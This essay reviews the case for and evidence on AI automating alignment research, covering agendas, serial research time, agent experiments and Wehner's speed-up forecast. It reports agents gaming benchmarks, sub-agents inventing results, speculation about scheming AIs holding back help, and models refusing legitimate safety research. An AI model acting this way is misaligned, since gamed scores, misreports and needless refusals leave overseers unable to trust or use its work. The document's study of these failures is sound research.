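When AIs can do alignment research, the people running them will choose from the research directions that somebody has already made clear enough to hand over, so any research done before then changes their options. If a topic has a written agenda, even an incomplete one, they can prompt the AI with it. Otherwise they will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. Nesov adds that the argument holds even for someone who thinks powerful AI is unlikely to arrive late.

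His main example is the mathematical work in agent foundations. He contrasts it with interpretability and control, which are more likely to be useful soon. An AI left to choose its own topics might also neglect agent foundations in favour of measurable problems. Chen and colleagues made a similar choice for their automated researchers, picking failures with benchmarks over harder problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows.

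The agenda's usefulness depends on what it contains. Suppose a theorist wants to design an agent that pursues a goal but lets people switch it off. If finishing its task is worth 10 to the agent and being switched off is worth 0, it has a reason to disable the switch. She could remove that reason by giving it a bonus of 10 for being switched off. But the agent would then have no reason to repair a broken switch if the repair reduced its payoff at all.

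She hasn't solved the problem, but she can leave a successor who could start from a precise statement of it, a solution that fails, an explanation of why it fails, and a test that any better solution must pass. If she had written only that agents should accept correction, the successor would have to work all this out again, and might settle for the bonus.

One commenter on Nesov's post thought that if AI help is near, researchers most need a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it will ultimately work. The theorist's test helps with verification. Evidence that her approach will work is harder to get, because she would have to show that her idealised agent is enough like the systems companies build.

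An example from mathematics suggests how valuable a precise question can be. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, proved a conjecture of Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. The conjecture, open since 2008, concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Aaronson and Ambainis had stated it precisely enough for someone else to prove. Much of agent foundations isn't yet stated this precisely, and even a correct proof can't show that the definitions fit real AI systems.

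### Is it worth the cost?

Charbel-Raphaël, one of the commenters, accepts that half a paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing for a future AI researcher. But he guesses that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Theory also takes time away from testing current models and from governance, and he is highly sceptical that it is the better use of that time.

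In a similar discussion about interpretability, another researcher was tempted to discount by a factor of about three any research that depends entirely on a massive speed-up. This discount applied if powerful AI arrives within about three years, rather than after more than ten. AIs doing research might quickly reinvent everything people had done, or they might be scheming and hold back when their help would matter most.

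Both figures are guesses, but the difference between them could change a decision. Suppose a year of theory would be worth 30 if there were decades to spare, and a year of experiments on current models is worth 5. Theory is still worth more if we divide its value by three, which gives 10, but not if we divide it by ten, which gives 3.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives some support to the experiments, because it notes that direct work aimed at short timelines also builds a research community, which could move to other problems if AI takes longer to arrive. Theory is also a hedge against that delay, since people could carry on with it.

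However, both discounts compare having little time with having a lot, so neither measures the effect of automation. With only five years, theory that needs decades is worth almost nothing without AI help, but 3 with it, even on the tenfold discount. If AI could soon run the experiments itself, their value might fall from 5 to 2. Theory would then be the worse project if people did all the research, but the better one if AI did most of it. So if Nesov is right, his argument may be a counterexample to the direction reading.

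Charbel-Raphaël also worries that agent foundations may be heading in the wrong direction, in which case giving it to AI researchers could entrench bad ideas. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that most alignment research at any given moment could be wrong, and that people might be unable to tell. It recounts how physicists gave up the aether only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

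This is a good reason not to leave AI a single, confidently stated agenda. It is a weaker reason to leave nothing, because an AI would still pick up assumptions from the papers in its training data. People can keep rival agendas going and write down what would show each one to be wrong. Charbel-Raphaël suggests giving AI less but better guidance, perhaps on methods or verification. The theorist could follow this advice without leaving her field, because her test for agents with an off switch could be useful even if her theory of agents is wrong.

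He also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who have invested in theory will look for reasons to continue. A harsher critic thought the argument mostly makes people feel better about what they are already doing. David Manheim thought the field had the opposite bias, with people treating their most likely forecast as certain and so undervaluing research that would matter a lot if the forecast was wrong.

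Doubts about motives don't show that the argument is mistaken, but it seems to justify too much, because almost any unfinished programme could serve as a prompt for an AI. One reader asked whether it would also cover an attempt to emulate a human brain without scanning one, and another replied that the key is still to tell good ideas from bad. Nesov gives a good answer to people who would drop agent foundations only because time is short, but he doesn't show that it deserves priority over other unfinished programmes, so someone who has never worked on it would need a separate reason to start.

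### Who decides what AI works on?

An agenda that only AI could finish is useful only if somebody gives it to AI researchers. Nikola Jurkovic, a commenter, thinks that researchers counting on AI labour should worry about whether laboratory leaders respect their work. He also expects a period when AI agents are very good at carrying out research but not at managing it. Companies would then be eager to hire human experts to supervise the agents, but would be less likely to choose people who lack clear credentials or good relations with them.

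John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought Jurkovic was wrong about who would decide. He argued that no company has a large, lasting lead, and that as long as one of them sells access to nearly the best models, outsiders can use them for any research they like. In his view, a theorist should therefore spend her time learning to use AI researchers productively rather than winning over executives.

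Lucas Teixeira replied that companies have most of the computing power and would keep more of it for their own research once AI could automate that research. Wentworth doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold back alignment research at all. Thane Ruthenis could imagine companies no longer selling their best models to the public, because attackers might misuse the models or because the companies could make more money by keeping them for their own use. He added that if progress sped up, a 90-day lead could become a gap as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Outsiders would then need privileged access to keep up.

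More recent evidence supports Ruthenis's view on access. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes the agents that companies use internally as the real frontier of AI capabilities. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, and people still set the higher-level directions. The startup that proved the quantum conjecture was an outsider, but it used a model that wasn't available to the public.

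Wentworth may still be right about theory, which often needs much less computing power than experiments. A theorist with a public model could get a lot done. But if her work has to be ready before a company deploys a dangerous system, slower progress with a weaker model may not be enough, and she would need the company to take up her agenda.

In either case she has to explain it well. An executive is unlikely to assign thousands of agents to a problem that only its author understands, and an outsider couldn't write a good prompt for it. Jurkovic considers whether AI agents might themselves see the value of an unpopular agenda and persuade the leaders. Credibility would then matter less, but people would again be relying on the AI's judgement.

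### The same topic but a different contribution

Under Nesov's argument, a theorist can keep her topic but may have to change what she does within it. Suppose she could spend five years either on the first part of a twenty-year proof or on stating the off-switch problem and designing tests for solutions. The proof might be the better project if human colleagues will continue it for decades, but stating the problem and designing the tests are probably worth more if AI will soon be able to do long proofs. Jenner's case for defining a good explanation before searching for explanations leads to similar advice.

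She also has to consider how people will judge the answers. The commenter who stressed verification thought that problems which are hard to explain or judge are less suitable for AI, because people should assume less good faith from AI researchers than from human ones. Manheim replied that such problems would still be worth investigating with AI, though people would have to set a higher bar for accepting the results. Manheim seems right, but the higher bar makes a test more valuable than another suggestive idea.

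The claim that a researcher need not change direction holds if she keeps the same problem and approach and only writes clearer notes. It is false if she replaces the proof with tests, because that changes her approach. A weaker claim, that she need not change topic, is easier to defend. Someone who would choose agent foundations with decades of human work ahead can reasonably still choose it with only a few years left and AI help on the way.

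### Soares's 1,000 person-years

Another reason to start early is that research needs serial time, the calendar time that adding people or AI systems can't shorten because each step depends on the one before. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a toy model of this in *A note about differential technological development*, which argues against alignment work that brings AGI closer.

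Suppose that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 fall into four chains that each take at least 25 years. If one person works on each chain from the start, 184 people could finish everything in 25 years, and a million people could do it no faster.

If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to succeed. Losing two years would make success impossible, even if it let people finish all 900 years of parallel research. A year of progress on a chain is therefore worth much more than a year of parallel work, which a larger team could do later.

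Soares admits that the real situation is more complicated. He thinks that studying how current systems behave is easier to divide among researchers, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds depends more on steps done in order. As he reads the history of science, a field often builds on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation knows enough to see the problem and is young enough to approach it differently. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however many people work on it.

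One commenter objected that all his examples were mathematical or theoretical, and that engineering can go much faster when more people work on it, as it has in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, but that many engineers could help once somebody finds the right framework.

There was also the practical objection that people can't favour serial work without knowing which work is serial, and they may find that out only by doing some of the parallel research first. Someone might spend years on a chain of serial work that an ordinary experiment would have shown to be unnecessary.

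### Would AI that thinks faster shorten the chains?

Having more AI researchers wouldn't shorten Soares's chains. One person would need 1,000 years for the whole programme and any number would need at least 25, so dividing up the work can make it at most 40 times faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes this kind of limit. If a share *p* of a job can go to *N* workers at once, the job gets faster by a factor of

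1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*),

which never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*).

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies a model of this form to people working with AI agents. The agents can divide the routine tasks among themselves, but a person has to think through the novel part. If that part is 20% of the work, an unlimited number of agents can make the whole job at most five times faster. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) discusses a similar limit in computation, where some problems must be solved one step at a time however many processors are available.

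An AI that thinks faster could partly overcome this limit by finishing each step sooner. If a 25-year chain of steps consisted only of thinking, an AI that thought 100 times as fast could finish it in three months. But a real chain may also include long experiments, waits for more capable models to study, and time for people to check results and agree on them. The figures below are invented for such a chain.

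| Part of the chain | Years with people alone | With AI that thinks 10 times faster | With AI that thinks 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking and proofs | 15 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Long experiments | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Waiting for more capable models | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Checking and agreement | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 11.5 | 10.15 |

Making the thinking another ten times faster would save less than two months. Most of the remaining time is spent waiting, and more intelligence helps with that only if it leads to a way to avoid the wait, such as a shorter experiment that answers the same question.

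Waiting for more capable models can matter because researchers sometimes can't learn what they need from simple systems. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* gives an example from image recognition. People can't interpret the features that small networks learn from handwritten digits, but they can interpret most of the features that much larger networks learn from photographs. Thinking faster about the small networks might not have helped. Agent foundations depends less on evidence from more capable systems, which is one reason people can work on it before the systems it is meant for exist.

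Checking is likely to be slow too. AI researchers might do decades of thinking in a year, but people would still have only that year to understand it. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. If so, an infinitely fast Claude would shorten a session by only a fifth. A person can run several sessions at once, but this doesn't help when each step depends on her response to the previous one.

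A company can remove the wait by letting AI review the work. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Doing the same with alignment theory would make a chain much shorter, but people could then build on a result that none of them had understood. They would still need to persuade others to act on it, which Byrnes thought could take decades.

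It is less clear whether AI could speed up the generational changes Soares describes. Instead of waiting for students who aren't attached to the old concepts, a developer might train new models on different selections of the literature. But it is hard to know whether those models would find better concepts.

If AI will think much faster than people, starting the slow experiments in a chain of research now could save more time than starting the thinking. Five years of human thinking would save about 18 days later if AI thought 100 times as fast. Starting a four-year experiment now could save up to four years, provided that its design doesn't depend on thinking nobody has done yet. A commenter on Nesov's post makes a similar point about ageing, where researchers spend much of their time collecting data on very slow processes. The more data they collect now, the easier it will be for AI to continue.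 In alignment, someone could follow a group of researchers for several years to see whether they get worse at catching errors as they rely more on AI.

Agent foundations research is mostly thinking, with few long experiments to start. If AI becomes very fast at that thinking, Soares's model gives little reason to begin the theory now, and the main remaining reason would be Nesov's point about directing AI researchers. But AI may not become that fast at forming concepts. If it only doubled the speed, roughly what Africa guessed for formalisation, five years of human thinking now would save two and a half years later, and Soares's reason for starting now would still be strong.

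## Which alignment research can AI already do?

AI agents can already search for better alignment methods if a computer can score each attempt. They can also do the engineering for research that is much less well-defined, but they have done badly at the research itself in tests so far. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning experiments, where progress is easiest to measure.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

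*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train models that are more capable than they are. To study this now, researchers have a weak model label examples and train a stronger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They want the stronger model to outperform the weak one.

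The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score).

The best score is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the best score is 80%, a student that scores 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points, or 0.75 of the gap.

In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best of these recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents could invent methods, run their own experiments and share what they learned on a forum. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, their best method recovered 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

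The comparison overstates the agents' advantage. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning known methods. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents use the test data to choose between methods, so some of the 0.97 probably comes from tuning to that particular test.

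A better test is to try the methods on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, still twice the human result. Another leading method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. That method relied heavily on the strong model's abilities before training, which were much weaker on code.

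Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original setting, but here it improved the score by only half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect that their way of drawing out the model's own preferences was too crude. This single attempt doesn't show that such methods fail on production models, but it provides no evidence that they work either.

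The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Others changed their prediction for a single test example and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it found. Limiting submissions suppressed the cheating only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours.

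People helped mainly by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some of the data more weight. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still recovered nearly three times as much of the gap as the two authors had. A fixed workflow made the agents much worse because they could no longer try an idea in a small test before committing to it.

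### Ten failures that people can measure

Chen's study is broader, covering ten alignment failures. In the first version, Chen and colleagues claimed that automated researchers can "reliably mitigate" alignment failures. In the later version, they dropped "reliably" from the title and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They began with a literature survey that other agents had prepared. Each agent then proposed a way to train a small open model, wrote a short paper on it, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent the model to a separate evaluator. The agents could change the training method and the data, but they couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use benchmark questions. A monitor read the code before each run to enforce these rules.

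The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed, combined across three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. The agents therefore had to improve on every benchmark. With two benchmarks, for example, closing 40% of one gap and 10% of the other would score 20%, while closing 50% of one and none of the other would score zero, although the ordinary average is 25% in both cases. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

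For all ten failures, the top method did better than the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also did better in almost all the audits where an AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, the gains didn't carry over, so the people who chose several different benchmarks for each failure deserve some of the credit.

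For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, had each written a paper on at least one of the ten, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

This doesn't show that the agents were better researchers. The people couldn't see how their ideas performed and then revise them, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. For three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A researcher with a week to experiment might well have fixed that. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison either. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods,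 and people then refine those methods.

The agents did no better when they started from a human idea. In 30 runs, they had to implement a researcher's proposal before trying anything else, and they scored about the same as in 30 runs where they chose for themselves. Both groups had read the same human-written literature, so the result suggests that one more idea added little to what people had already published, not that human ideas are useless.

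Chen and colleagues detected cheating by AI agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and agents that did could be harder to catch.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version Sonnet produced scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. It used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet was optimizing for this audit, which covers only some of what a company needs from alignment training.

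The study is limited mostly by what its benchmarks leave out. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Agents also can't search for ways to fix failures nobody has noticed, because no benchmark exists for them. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and agents couldn't test hundreds of methods against those as quickly.

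By October 2026, other researchers were extending this approach. *ReSI* (2026) repeatedly uses automated experiments to develop safety training for a particular model's weaknesses, and checks each update against a fixed standard. Outside alignment, *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that agents improved results on all 20 scientific benchmarks it covers, by an average of 4.4% to 10.4% depending on the agent. Some of these gains came from standard techniques rather than new ideas. On a task of finding cones in images of Mars, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the original detector with another well-known one and raised the score from 16.5 to 30.4.

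### Two research questions without a score

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resembles the data it learned from. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded what the agents wrote.

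Each main run used Claude Opus 4.8 and lasted six days, with $3,000 to spend on AI use and further credit for computing. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired computing problems and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but otherwise the agents did all the engineering. Eleven of the study's coauthors had made predictions beforehand, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

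The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, wrote that the "experiments and methodological choices were bizarre, and hard to understand." The agent working on changes in data tried a few ways to detect them inside the model, failed, and concluded that no such method would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion a huge leap.

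The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the ones the authors had started with. But the agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and dropped the most ambitious ones within about ten hours. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human authors later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to design a better experiment or start again. These reviews don't show that AI can already recognise good research that it can't produce, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

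Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to misrepresent results. Assistants working for the main agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agents caught all five. The papers failed because of poor judgement. This is closer to the failure without scheming that Bowkis and colleagues describe than to sabotage, although in this case the human reviewers noticed it.

These are only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Some of the study's lead authors are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. The agents also had to submit a paper, even if they had found nothing worth publishing. To check whether the software around the model had caused the mistakes, the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.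 The new agent used real data, which was an improvement, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

Grading by AI is cheaper and gives more favorable results. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports an AI reviewer's scores for 117 papers that agents wrote for about $9 each. Of the 39 by Claude Code, 21% met the acceptance standard for ICLR, another leading conference. But the same reviewer gave accepted human papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, so its scores barely distinguished them. The detailed reviews by Nguyen and Africa are better evidence, even though there are only two.

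### Choosing projects and catching mistakes

Agents that are poor at redirecting a project may also be of little help in choosing one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, and models had to predict which one in each pair the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, plus or minus about ten percentage points, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Most models did little better than guessing.

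Before discussing the proposals, even the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs where the researchers were confident after discussion and one proposal scored at least two points higher out of five. The models did worse than people even on these clearer cases. But the test measures whether a model picks the proposal people preferred, which may not be the one that would have produced better research, so a model with good but unusual judgment would also do badly.

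Wen and colleagues suggest that many inexpensive attempts could make up for an agent's lack of taste about which ideas will work. This is plausible when each attempt takes about an hour and produces a score. It is much less plausible for the personas question, because even after a hundred attempts, someone would still have to decide which, if any, had answered it.

Agents with similar scores can also differ in how carefully they work. *SAEScientist-Bench* (September 2026) tests agents on interpretability by asking them to find the feature inside a model that best represents a given concept. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the feature experts had identified about equally often. However, Opus 5 compared an average of 80 candidates and repeatedly wrote new tests for that feature, while Sonnet 5 compared about 14. Opus 5's thoroughness would probably be more useful on a problem with no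 known answer.

People still seem to be needed most for setting up the problem. *Aligning Autoresearch* (30 October 2026) studies how people and agents create benchmarks together, and reports that people still play a pivotal role in coming up with the ideas. It also introduces a test of whether agents can locate cheating in a piece of work, and concludes that current agents aren't good enough at this. Experiments like Chen's depend on both skills, since somebody has to choose what to measure and notice when an agent has gamed the measure.

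Even a capable agent may refuse to do alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues report no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in safety-related research. To use such models for alignment research, a company would have to train them to distinguish research on dangerous behaviour from the behaviour itself.

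### How much faster does research go?

AI companies publish their own measures of how much research AI does for them. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts of the task under close direction. Anthropic says none of the work it measured is fully autonomous.

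These are Anthropic's own figures, calculated from internal records such as Slack messages, and the company says it used its own models to make the ratings. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor key metrics. Until they do, the rise from under 1% to 26% is good evidence that Anthropic delegates far more than it did, but weak evidence of exactly how much.

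The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude instantly did work that takes up 26% of research time, and everything else stayed the same, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with much of the rest, so the real speed-up could be higher. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

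The 26% covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, most of which isn't about safety. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for all research and development, and about 12% of that for the AI-driven part. Anthropic notes that computing power is a poor measure of effort, but these shares are small enough that Claude could lead a quarter of all the research and a much larger or smaller fraction of the alignment research.

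In early September, OpenAI also published an update on automating research, *Research acceleration*, which Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", though people still set the priorities. It defines this intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

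Asking staff how much AI helps them is an unreliable alternative. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

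In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher described working on parameter decomposition, an attempt to break a model's internal workings into simpler parts. The researcher estimated that AI had recently made this work perhaps 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a year earlier, and thought that another six to twelve months of better tools could raise the speedup to 3 to 5 times, even if the models themselves stopped improving.

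The team had spent most of its time training small models with many different settings, looking at the results and trying again. Agents could do several rounds of this and show people the most interesting results. Two months later, the researcher cut the estimate for the current work to 1.5 to 2 times, because the team had moved from toy models to real ones. Training now took more than three hours instead of less than one, the measurements were harder to interpret, and people had to think much more about what to try.

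This is one person's guess, but it suggests that a forecast for a whole field such as interpretability can be too broad to help someone choose a project. The agenda became much less suitable for automation in two months, although the researcher, the topic and the basic approach stayed the same.

### What this means for choosing a project

A researcher who plans to spend the year looking for training methods that improve existing benchmark scores should probably choose something else. By Chen's figures, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, not counting the chips, while one researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours. Refining the agents' methods or testing them on larger models may still be worth a researcher's time.

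Agents can do this work now, so the researcher could use them whether people or AI systems eventually finish the research. The project loses value in both cases, so this isn't evidence against the same-either-way claim. The claim is weakened only if she should avoid a project because of what AI will do later, and the experiments provide less evidence about that.

Benchmark results give some reason to expect the range of alignment research AI can do to grow quickly. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that they had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. A reproduced result is much easier to check than a study design, so progress on design could be slower. But a researcher starting a two-year project shouldn't assume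 that, when she finishes it, agents will still make the mistakes Kirgis and colleagues found.

The experiments are more useful for deciding how to prepare. One suggestion discussed earlier was that researchers should write project proposals for AI to carry out later. For problems with a clear score, Chen's 30 runs from human ideas suggest that detailed proposals would add little, and Wen's agents needed only vague and varied starting points. Good benchmarks seem much more valuable, because agents can't search without them, overfit when there is only one, and exploit flaws in them that nobody expected.

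That favours turning an alignment problem into several different tests and finding ways to cheat on them before an agent does, which would be worth doing even without automation. The choice is harder when a problem can't yet be measured. A detailed proposal might help an agent a great deal in that case, but nobody has run the equivalent of Chen's comparison to find out.

Researchers have also measured little of the work that matters most for the handover. The experiments don't test whether agents can combine many studies into a sound judgement about whether a system is safe, or whether reviewers would notice if the agents got it wrong. They don't test agent foundations either, so a theorist can't use them to estimate whether AI will speed up her work twofold or a hundredfold. The case for starting long chains of theory now depends on the size of that speedup.

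Researchers could start to test how well AI does alignment theory by adapting the method that Kirgis and colleagues used. Researchers with an unpublished theory paper could give an agent their question and a week to work on it, then grade the result. Theory needs few experiments, so a trial would mainly require a few thousand dollars for the agent and several days of the researchers' time. A few such trials would be a small sample, but they would provide more direct evidence about theory than benchmark searches do.

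## Does it matter whether AI speeds up safety or capabilities first?

AI that is excellent at alignment research will be of little use if it arrives after AI that can take over the world. It also has to speed up alignment research enough to keep pace with capabilities research, which the same models will be speeding up.

Existing forecasts treated AI research as a single field, so Jan Wehner tried to predict which parts AI would speed up first. He describes two possible futures. In one, AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast in 2030, but alignment research doesn't get that speedup until 2032 because it depends more on new ideas and has less clear measures of success. In the other, AI solves key safety problems in 2030, while a shortage of computing power holds back capabilities research until 2032. The second future seems much safer because people would have the solutions before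 they urgently need them.

### Wehner's forecast

Wehner compared five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research. To estimate the order in which AI would make them ten times as fast as they are today, he scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score means AI should be able to speed up the area more easily.

He then took a weighted average. Two factors have a weight of 2.5. One is the quality of feedback, or how easily people can tell success from failure. The other is how much progress depends on labour rather than computing power, since extra AI labour helps less when researchers are waiting for chips. Whether the work is routine engineering or needs insight has a weight of 1.5, and the length of its tasks has a weight of 1. Companies' incentive to automate the area has a weight of 0.5, the risk that a scheming AI would sabotage it has 0.4, and the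 amount of available training data has 0.2.

| Research area | Kind | Feedback | Dependence on labour | Weighted average of all seven factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that turns models into agents | Capabilities | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and use | Capabilities | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| Generating and selecting data | Capabilities | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
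| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
| AI control | Safety | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Pretraining algorithms | Capabilities | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |

The capabilities areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21, so Wehner forecasts that most capabilities research will get its tenfold speed-up first.

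The two most heavily weighted factors almost cancel out. Feedback puts capabilities research 1.18 points ahead, while dependence on labour puts safety research 1.05 points ahead. Without the feedback factor, the two averages would differ by only 0.08. The forecast therefore depends heavily on Wehner's view that success is harder to recognise in safety research. The experiments so far support this view, since agents have done well when a computer could score their work and badly when it couldn't.

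The numbers are rough. Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and combined his own ratings with those of three chatbots. He warns that the result is sensitive to the weights, and that better AI might speed up every area at nearly the same time. The scores also don't measure time, so a gap of 1.24 points could mean that safety research lags by a few months or by several years.

### Would longer tasks slow capabilities research?

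One commenter thought Wehner had overemphasized scheming, which would mostly affect safety research. The commenter argued that AI systems might well not scheme, in which case safety and capabilities research could speed up together, but withdrew part of this objection after noticing how little weight Wehner had given scheming. Wehner replied that he had halved that weight because he was unsure, and that removing the factor wouldn't change his conclusion.

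The commenter's other objection was to Wehner's scores for task length, which were almost equal for safety and capabilities research. Once an AI does well at most week-long tasks, the obvious way to test whether a new version is better is to give it harder tasks, which will take a long time to produce results. Companies would have to speed up these tests or find a quicker measure that predicts the results. The equivalent test in safety research would be to let an AI gain enough power to take over and see whether it does. Nobody could run that test, so safety researchers already rely on substitutes, many of which are quick.

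Wehner was willing to defer to the commenter on this, but asked why capabilities tasks would take longer. The commenter then decided that the real problem was feedback, with two exceptions. People can improve efficiency without making a model more capable, so they have no new abilities to measure. For pretraining, they can use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

To estimate how much this would change the forecast, we can lower the feedback scores of the other three capabilities areas to the safety average of 3.43. The gap between safety and capabilities then halves to 0.62, and three safety areas overtake both post-training and data generation. This probably exaggerates the effect, because some safety tests will also take longer, such as those for failures that take days to appear.

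Another commenter, Ben West, suggested that some research benefits from large amounts of mediocre work. Many mediocre ideas for pretraining are probably not much use, but researchers studying AI control can learn from many examples of an AI planting a flaw in code, even if the flaws would fool only amateurs. Wehner agreed that this favours control research and tests for dangerous capabilities.

### How much research could a pause produce?

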